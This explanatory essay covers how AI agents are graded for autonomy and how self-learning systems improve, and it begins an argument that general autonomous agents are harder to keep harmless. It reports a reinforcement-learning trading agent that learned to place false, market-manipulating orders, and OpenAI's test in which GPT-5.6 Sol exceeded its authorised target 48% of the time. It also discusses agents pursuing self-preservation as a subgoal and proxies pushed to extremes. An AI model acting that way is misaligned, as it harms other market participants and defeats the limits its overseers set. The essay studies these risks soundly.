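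An agent can also be autonomous in choosing how to pursue a goal that people have set. King and colleagues describe an experiment by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, who simulated a financial market and trained a trading agent in it by reinforcement learning. While trying out actions, the agent placed false orders, which mislead other traders about demand. These orders were profitable, so training reinforced them and the agent kept using them. The researchers had set the goal of making a profit but had not told the agent to manipulate the market.

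Companies emphasise different parts of autonomy when they define agents. According to *Defining AI Agents*, OpenAI defines them as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A system that follows a fixed script overnight might satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

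Choosing goals is rarer and harder to define. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the top level of their scale of goal complexity for agents that can generate their own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. None of the four systems they rated reached it. But the same aim can be both a goal and a means. If the general agent in the warehouse decides to find a new paper supplier, the search is a goal for its next few hours of work and a means to the company's goal of lower costs. Setting intermediate goals like this is part of almost any long task, and is quite different from replacing the goal of lower costs with one of the agent's own.

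People set an agent's permissions and can change them without any change in its abilities. A manager might require approval for every contract one day and drop the requirement the next. An agent can also exceed its permission. For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is the company's own evaluation of one kind of situation, so the 0% result is weak evidence of how Astra behaves in other situations. The test does at least separate the ability to choose means from the permission to act, which the word "autonomous" can conflate. Both models could choose their means, but only Astra stayed within its permission throughout the test.

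### Scales that grade independence

Scales for grading automation are older than current AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the car industry's standard, which runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions.

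Morris and colleagues, who graded AI systems by performance and generality, gave autonomy a separate scale with six levels. At level 0, people work without AI. At the higher levels, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an "agent", meaning a fully autonomous system. A grammar checker is a tool, and a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. They kept the scales separate because greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not require anyone to use them. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, an examiner will want a car without automation for a driving test.

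Autonomy and capability are not completely separate, because each level of autonomy needs some minimum capability. Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous system would know when to ask a person for help, which they consider one of the abilities that make autonomy workable.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what the user still has to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, the paper imagines giving one agent the same request at every level, without changing its model, tools or computer. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

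| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on a shared plan, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, asks for the user's views and revises the work on request |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step confirmed |
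| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may have a lot of autonomy if it processes figures all day unsupervised. An agent with a browser, a terminal and an email account has far more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

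A user's formal role may be very different from their role in practice. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can run a profitable business as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. A level 4 agent with such a user is, in effect, close to level 5. *Defining AI Agents* describes a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

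Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent's autonomy level as well as declaring it. The tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a person helps, at first only by approving or rejecting steps and then more actively, until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

That procedure measures something useful, but not quite what their definition describes. Suppose developers give two warehouse agents identical software and require no approvals. If one agent can handle the purchasing alone and the other needs a buyer's advice, the test puts them at different levels, even though the developers made the same design choice. The agents differ in capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep out of the scale. A weak agent that nobody supervises would get a low score, though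 it may be the more worrying of the two.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI agents on separate scales for autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Their autonomy scale adapts the levels used for driving automation. At level 1 the system does a single task by itself, at level 3 it does most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. Efficacy means how much the agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy rating, 3 out of 5, as one with considerable powers that has to act through people. The efficacy scale distinguishes a program that recommends share trades from one that makes them.

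Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that autonomy and generality are only loosely connected. Waymo's self-driving cars score 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, robustly aligned with what people want and limited in its capabilities. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes building fully autonomous agents at all.

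Chan and colleagues offer no levels. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if someone had designed it for a measurable objective;
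- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or its predictions reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and decides for itself which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that using the word does not reduce developers' responsibility. Their four characteristics of agency do not include choosing one's own goals, so a system could have all four to a high degree and still pursue exactly the objective somebody gave it.

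### A thermostat, a chess engine, a self-driving car and a coding agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale can give the same system a very different grade from Feng and colleagues' scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated a Waymo car, the Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo can stand in here for a chess engine, and Claude for a coding agent. Feng and colleagues put the coding agents SWE-agent and Devin at level 4. The remaining grades follow from the wording of the levels.

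| System | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how much it does alone | Feng and colleagues: what is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1: a single automated task | 5: it never asks anyone |
| Chess engine in a match | 3, as for AlphaGo | 5: nobody can influence a move |
| Self-driving car | 4, as for Waymo | About 4: it may ask for human help in unusual situations |
| Coding agent | 3, as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 4, as for SWE-agent and Devin |

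The thermostat has the lowest grade on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which depends on how much of the work the system does by itself, because a thermostat can do little. It shares the highest grade on Feng and colleagues' scale because that scale depends on how much the system involves its user, and a thermostat doesn't involve its user at all. Its owner can change the target temperature, but that amounts to a new request.

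The chess engine's grade depends on what counts as its job. AlphaGo got 3 because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical faults. If its job is only to choose moves, it does the whole job alone, which fits the description of level 4 better. The use matters more on the other scale, where the same chess engine is at level 1 when it analyses a finished game at the player's request and at level 5 when it plays a match. So a grade describes a system in a particular use, and anyone who quotes one should also name the use.

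Neither column shows how much damage a mistake could do. A thermostat at level 5 can do little harm because it only switches the heating on and off, while a coding agent one level lower may be able to delete a company's database. Efficacy captures part of that difference. Chan and colleagues' list captures another part, since a thermostat acts directly and has a goal, but it doesn't plan and someone has specified its every response.

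### METR's time horizon

According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy. The figure quoted most often is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR first gives the tasks, mostly software tasks, to human experts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the experts who succeeded, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. People fail if they give up, answer wrongly or take more than eight hours. The AI agents have no time limit and fail only if they answer wrongly.

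Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is 15 minutes.

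Measured time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. For most of the 14 models it re-estimated, the new value fell within the earlier confidence interval. The trend is more reliable than the exact minutes, because a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

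The measurement no longer works well for the strongest models. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, a tester needs to see the model fail enough tasks. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

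The closest result for GPT-6 Astra comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which measures what the model can do without chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The S-shaped curve was a poor fit there too, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The paper's horizon is not comparable with METR's, because it excludes chain of thought and uses different tasks. The choice of tasks makes a large difference even for ordinary agents. In early 2026, horizons estimated from the WeirdML benchmark were almost four times as long as METR's.

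A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that anyone can safely leave the system alone for 16 hours. The hours are those of a human expert, and the agent may need more or less time for the same work. At the 50% horizon it also fails half its attempts. With the curve above and b = 1, a company that wanted 95% success would have to keep to tasks one nineteenth as long, which for a 16-hour horizon is about 50 minutes. (The real slope varies from model to model.)

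The score also treats all failures alike, so wiping a disk counts the same as returning a wrong number. A low score doesn't mean that a system needs supervision, since a thermostat would fail every task in METR's collection but runs unattended all winter.

In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR describes exploring evaluations of propensity, which would assess whether AI systems might take catastrophic actions in practice, not only whether they are capable of them. A manager deciding whether the warehouse agent may sign contracts alone needs evidence of both capability and propensity, and the time horizon measures only capability.

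## Self-learning: improving from one's own experience

An agent like the paper company's fixed ordering rule can work alone for years without improving. A self-learning system improves from data that its own actions produce. Its behaviour therefore limits what it can learn, just as a buyer who never tries a new supplier never finds out what that supplier charges.

### How rewards become estimates

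One of the simplest methods is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, called Q, for each action in each situation. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every action, the agent corrects one entry:

Q becomes Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

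Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q′ is the highest table entry for the situation it has now reached. γ again sets how much later rewards count. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The part in brackets is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, so an entry settles once results match it.

Suppose a purchasing agent can ask a supplier for a discount and gets a reward of 1 when the supplier agrees. The deal then ends, so the value of the next situation is 0. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and an entry that starts at 0, two successes have these effects:

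- first success: 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5
- second success: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5) = 0.75

A third success brings the entry to 0.875, and it goes on approaching 1.

The term γ max Q′ had no effect in this example, but it matters when a reward comes late. Suppose the agent must request a price list before it can ask for the discount, and the request itself earns no reward. With the discount entry at 0.75, the next request for a price list raises the entry for that action from 0 to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0), or about 0.34. The agent will now tend to request price lists, although it has never received a reward for doing so. In the same way, a game program can learn that an early move is good when the only reward comes at the end.

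An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might keep haggling with the same supplier and never find a cheaper one. Designers therefore make agents act at random some of the time, as in the crude learning program that Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue. These experiments have almost no consequences in a simulation, but when an agent works for a company, each one is an email to a real supplier.

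A table also becomes impossible when there are as many situations as chess has positions. Engineers then use a neural network, whose parameters (weights) produce the estimates for all situations. What the network learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

### AlphaZero: self-learning in a narrow system

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. Its engineers supplied the rules and a reward for the final result. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through hundreds of continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network alone would pick. The program plays both sides to the end of the game. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that it gives more probability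 to the moves the search favored and forecasts the actual result more accurately. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, credits AlphaZero, which Silver helped create, with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But AlphaZero was still narrow, with a separate network trained for each game. Its engineers also froze the weights before it played outside opponents, so it learned nothing from those matches.

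Board games suit this method because the rules make a perfect simulator and nobody can dispute the result. Silver and Sutton concede that such systems did not extend to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Mathematics falls between games and such open-ended problems. AlphaProof, a more recent DeepMind program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks every step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

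### Where a system can store what it learns

Suppose the general agent in the warehouse learns that a supplier gives 5% off orders placed before noon on Mondays. This discovery can be stored in four places.

- It can go into the weights before release, if the agent makes the discovery during training. Every copy of the model then has it.
- It can sit in the context, which is the input the model receives with each request, including a record of the work so far. The discount influences the agent's choices until the record ends or the harness deletes that part of it.
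- It can go into an external memory. The harness saves a note in a file and puts it back into the context the following Monday. The note lasts until someone removes it, and people can read it.
- It can go into the weights after release, if the company goes on training the model on the agent's results.

Only the last three let a system keep changing after release. A chatbot with frozen weights can still behave differently from one week to the next if it can write to a memory.

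Researchers disagree about whether context and memory count as learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the interviewers told Sutton that chatbots remember things about their users, and he replied that "their weights never change". Yet the paper he wrote with Silver allows adaptation "by any means", including within the context. The broad definition is more useful for judging what a system might do, because an agent can change how it deals with a supplier, for example, even if its weights stay the same.

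Sutton's deeper reason for insisting on weights is that training built the concepts a language model uses, and he wants the model to keep building them. His former student Khurram Javed illustrates this with people who lose proprioception, the inner sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written instruction to watch their feet would be a poor substitute for that practice.

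### What carried-over state did for GPT-6 Astra

Even so, a system can learn a surprising amount within its context. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's test, puts a system into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the aim. The system has to try things, work out how the game responds, infer what counts as success and then plan. The test therefore measures how well a system learns from its own actions within a single game.

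ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state from earlier moves, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the history when it grows long.

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness, at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at high effort. The different effort settings do not explain the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, and at high effort it scored only 54.8% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The model was the same each time, so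 new weights cannot explain the gap either.

OpenAI had already found the likely mechanism in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a stake in this result, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra suggest the same thing.

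The gap may overstate the value of memory in general. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it tests them under conditions they were not trained for. The games also have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, as ARC Prize stresses. Within those limits, Astra learned fast. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But a company could not tell from either score whether Astra would get better at buying paper over a year.

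### Why it is hard to keep changing the weights

An agent that handled purchasing for a year would accumulate far more experience than fits in its context, and an external memory helps only if the agent retrieves the right note when it needs it. Changing the model's weights avoids both limits but creates the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge.

This can happen in a forecaster with only two weights. The first weight is the normal demand for printer paper, 40 boxes a week. The second is the extra demand in the week when tax returns are due, and it starts at 0. The forecast is the first weight in an ordinary week and the sum of the two in tax week. In the first tax week, the forecast is 40 but the company ships 60, so the error is 20. Each weight that contributed to the forecast then moves by its step size times the error. If both step sizes are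 0.5, both weights rise by 10. The forecast for tax week becomes 50 + 10 = 60, which is right, but the forecast for an ordinary week becomes 50, although demand in those weeks is still 40.

If the first weight instead has a step size of 0.05 and the second 0.95, the weights become 41 and 19. The forecast for tax week is again 60, and the forecast for an ordinary week is off by only one box. The first half of Sutton's proposed remedy applies this idea by giving every weight its own step size and keeping most of them tiny. Nobody can set billions of step sizes by hand, so the system has to learn them as well.

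The second half deals with loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. Sutton's explanation is that a network starts with random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide. Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts the existing weights but never adds fresh variety. Continual backpropagation, a modified version that Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which of them are useful. Reducing one of the two problems can worsen the other, since weights that hardly change preserve old knowledge but limit new learning.

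Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but this is more a forecast than a result, because he also said he hoped to combine the two remedies over the next couple of years. Around the time he and Javed founded Oak Lab to do this, he called today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Javed does not think anyone could simply apply the new algorithms to an existing language model, because the model would have to learn its step sizes along with everything else, which means training it from scratch.

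According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab says on its website that its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Replay, in which engineers mix old examples with new ones, is a common defence against forgetting. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology.

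Some companies do update weights after release, but more cautiously. Javed's example is Tab, which suggests the next piece of code in the programming tool Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update from the whole batch. This is more like a series of releases than a system that learns as it works. The variety of the batch protects against forgetting, but a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. The method also doesn't work for an agent with a single stream of experience.

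### Experience in place of human data

In an April 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton present self-learning as the way to superhuman intelligence. They argue that imitating people can produce competence in many fields but probably not much more. They also argue that developers will soon have used up most of the high-quality human data, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. The agents they propose differ from the chatbots of the time in four ways.

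An agent would learn from one long stream of experience, whereas most chatbots have started afresh with each conversation. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and diet for months and accept a bad week if it led to a better year. The agent's actions would be grounded, meaning that it could act in the world as well as talk, for example by running code or operating a telescope. Its rewards would also be grounded, meaning that they would come from the consequences of its actions. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it has to guess how the cake will turn out, so an agent that learns from someone who eats the cake may discover good recipes that the expert would have marked down. Finally, the agent would not have to reason in human terms. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical event by spirits.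 It would have to test its beliefs against the world to move beyond such explanations.

People would still have to say what they want. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a separate network turns it into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and step counts. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. The agent has to learn which actions raise the reward and what effects they have. The system still relies heavily on human judgement, but people judge outcomes rather than each action. The paper presents this as one possible approach and reports no test of it.

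Sutton and Javed argue that agents should keep learning after release because of what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton rejects synthetic data for the same reason, since a program that generates data is far simpler than the real world.

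One of the podcast's interviewers objected that self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers keep fixing the simulator whenever it doesn't match reality, and that an agent should do this for itself. Both can be right, because human repair seems to work for driving, where the market is large enough to pay for the engineers. It would be less useful in the paper company's warehouse, because nobody is going to build a simulator of its suppliers.

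### An agent that builds its own concepts

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) is an earlier and more technical programme for how an agent might organise a lifetime of experience. It sets out twelve steps towards an agent that maximises reward through continual sensing and acting. A central rule, "temporal uniformity", is that the agent has no special training periods separate from its use, and that if it learns or plans at all, it does so at every moment.

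Their basic agent has four parts. Perception condenses the history into a summary of the current situation. Policies choose actions. Value functions estimate future reward, as the Q table does. A transition model predicts what will follow from an action. The agent plans in the background, using the model to imagine the results of possible actions and improving its policies accordingly.

The early steps study continual learning in settings hardly more complicated than the two-weight forecaster, and the later ones study abstraction. For example, a warehouse robot might find that one feature of its situation, being at the loading door, matters a great deal. It makes reaching the door a subtask and learns a policy for it, together with a rule for when to stop. It then learns to predict where that policy leads and what reward it collects on the way, so it can plan with "go to the door" as a single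 step, without considering each turn of its wheels. In the eleventh step, an architecture called Oak, the agent also keeps checking whether its features and subtasks are useful and replaces those that never help it plan, without needing a person to supply concepts such as "door".

People still choose the agent's sensors, its possible actions, its learning algorithms and, above all, its reward. Sutton and colleagues treat the reward as a signal from the environment. They say much less than the later paper about how a user would redirect the agent to a new task, a serious gap for anyone who wants a general assistant.

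The plan's creators acknowledge that much is missing. In 2022 they did not know how an agent should learn perception, and they warned that their first prototype might not be very impressive. In a later version, summarised in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), all components learn continually and every weight has its own learned step size. In 2026 Sutton still called continual deep learning, the second of the twelve steps, perhaps the most important because it would make the rest possible. He also said that he knew of no system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is one, since it did this for board games and Atari video games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done so with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

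### Learning mostly by watching

Trial and error is unsuitable when a single mistake could be disastrous. A car, for example, cannot be left to learn from experience that it should not drive off a bridge. This problem is central to Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, written when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Wang explains in a review of the same title that LeCun wants machines to learn largely by observation because interacting with the real world is expensive and dangerous.

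The core of his design is a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the agent's actions would change. It learns by self-supervision, for example by predicting a hidden part of a video from the rest. In the joint embedding architecture mentioned in the abstract that Benzon reproduces, the model converts what it sees into a compact summary and predicts the next summary rather than every detail. It might predict that a lorry will turn left without predicting how the leaves behind it will move. To act, the agent runs possible sequences of actions through the model and picks the one predicted to best meet its objectives.

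LeCun wants behaviour to come from "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards (quoted in a summary by Wollowski, 2024). The designers build in a fixed measure of cost, something like discomfort, and the agent learns to predict it. This is closer to the Alberta Plan than it sounds, because the built-in cost is also a number chosen by someone other than the agent. The larger difference is that LeCun's agent would learn much of what it knows by watching events it did not cause. That makes it less of a self-learning system than the other two, although it is meant to be just as autonomous.

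### What language models already do

Developers of language models have meanwhile adopted part of this programme. After training a model on human text, a company can give it tasks with a checkable result, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The model tries many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This self-learning happens before release, and Silver and Sutton cite such work as a sign that the transition may have begun.

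| Design | What people specify | What the agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | A goal in words, the available signals and actions, feedback on results | Which actions work, a model of their effects, better ways to reason |
| Alberta Plan | The reward, sensors, actions and learning algorithms | Its own features, subtasks, skills and world model |
| LeCun | The built-in costs, the structure of the system and much of what it watches | A world model, a forecast of future costs, plans |
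| Language model with tools and reinforcement learning | The text, the training tasks and checks, and later each user's request | Which ways of reasoning and using tools succeed |

Training that combines human text with reinforcement learning has not stalled so far. In the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. Both camps can cite these scores as support, because they don't show how much of the gain came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still expect a lot from language models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

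Silver disagrees with them. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Fortune, 2026). In its mission statement, included in Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company promises a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. Huang and Lin, writing for the investor Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, add that there will be no pre-training. This is stricter than Oak Lab's position, since Javed accepts any amount of pre-training as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

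On the company's blog, Silver also called the project his life's work, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). These statements describe an aim, which outsiders cannot test. When Fortune asked about a round of new hires in September 2026, the company confirmed them and declined to comment further. For now the best evidence in the project's favour is AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator and an undisputed reward, neither of which would be available to a learner of "all knowledge".

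### Three separate properties

A self-learning system can be narrow. One example outside games is a video site's recommender, which only ranks clips. It picks the next clip, records whether the viewer watches it and uses the result to adjust later choices. It continues to learn after release, and nobody approves the individual recommendations. Its reward is also grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, since likes and visits are among the signals they list.

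Generality, autonomy and self-learning can occur in any combination. In the table, "general" loosely means broad and does not imply AGI, and "autonomous" means that no person approves each step.

| System | General | Autonomous | Self-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | No | No | No |
| Thermostat or fixed ordering rule | No | Yes | No |
| Ordering program that learns from results while a buyer approves every order | No | No | Yes |
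| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Yes, before release only |
| Recommender system | No | Yes | Yes, after release too |
| Language model trained only on human text, answering questions | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot that its company retrains on users' ratings of its answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| General purchasing agent with fixed weights and no saved memory | Yes | Yes | Only within one task's context |
| General purchasing agent whose training continues | Yes | Yes | Yes, after release too |

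## Does generality combined with autonomy make harm harder to limit?

The general agent in the paper company's warehouse can send email, sign contracts and write code without asking anyone. Many researchers think such a system is harder to keep harmless than either a narrow machine that works alone or a general system that only answers questions. Their argument has four premises:

1. An instruction to a general agent leaves more unsaid than the specification of a narrow tool.
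2. An agent that pursues its instruction hard enough can push whatever the instruction omits to extremes.
3. Agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental subgoals, such as keeping resources and staying switched on.
4. When people approve fewer steps, mistakes take effect before anyone sees them.

A well-meant order could do damage because of what it omits and the pressure on those omissions. An agent might become hard to correct because of the shared subgoals, and people might try to correct it too late because approvals are missing. The evidence for the four premises is uneven, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

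### What an instruction leaves unsaid

The company's fixed ordering rule can only order enough paper to bring stock back up to 200 boxes. An engineer can work out the worst case before switching it on. If the stock count wrongly reads zero, the rule orders 200 boxes that nobody needs, and the company has to store them.

The general agent is told to keep purchasing costs down. The instruction doesn't mention keeping the shelves full, buying paper that works in customers' printers, being truthful in emails to suppliers or leaving the stock database intact. These requirements didn't have to be spelled out for the ordering rule, because it couldn't write emails or alter a database. As the agent gets more tools, the instruction leaves out more of the requirements it needs, even if the wording is no vaguer than before.

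The company can add conditions such as "never let a shelf run empty", but the agent could satisfy that one with paper so cheap that it jams. Each new condition covers a case that somebody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call a complete specification of what people want "impractical, if not impossible". They compare the problem to contracts between people, which also leave cases out because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking everything through takes too much effort. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points to another idea from the same branch of economics, the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can observe only imperfectly.

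Yet companies hire people on incomplete contracts every day, and it usually works, because employees know much that their contracts omit. Language models have much of this knowledge too, which is a serious objection to the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tested the objection on a well-known example by Stuart Russell, in which a future system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives.

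GPT-4o could evidently fill that gap. But Thorstad named the harmful method and asked about it, whereas the purchasing agent would have to notice for itself, halfway through a long task, that its employer would forbid a cheap next step. Models also sometimes exceed limits people have set, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's test of authorised targets. Astra never did in that test, so the problem may shrink a good deal as models improve. The premise about omissions is true of instructions, but how much an omission matters depends on the model that reads them.

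### How optimisation pushes omissions to extremes

Leaving something out of an agent's goal may do little harm if the agent makes only a modest effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens when the effort never stops. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but they compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot, their word for any AI agent, a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, so the goal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. The robot then keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

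One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the goal. The total value to them is the sum of the system's scores on all four. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Suppose also that no score can fall below 0, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

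| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total value rises at first, because revenue and engagement started low, and then falls below its starting point. A designer who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress and miss the fall in total value.

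The omitted attributes end at zero because, as long as some diversity is left, the robot can give up a little of it to gain a little revenue, so it continues until none is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

How bad that is depends on how low the minimum is. In the example, the designers lose about a quarter of the original value. But if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the total eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes. This result also requires, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. That usually holds where returns diminish, so that the tenth unit of something is worth less than the first.

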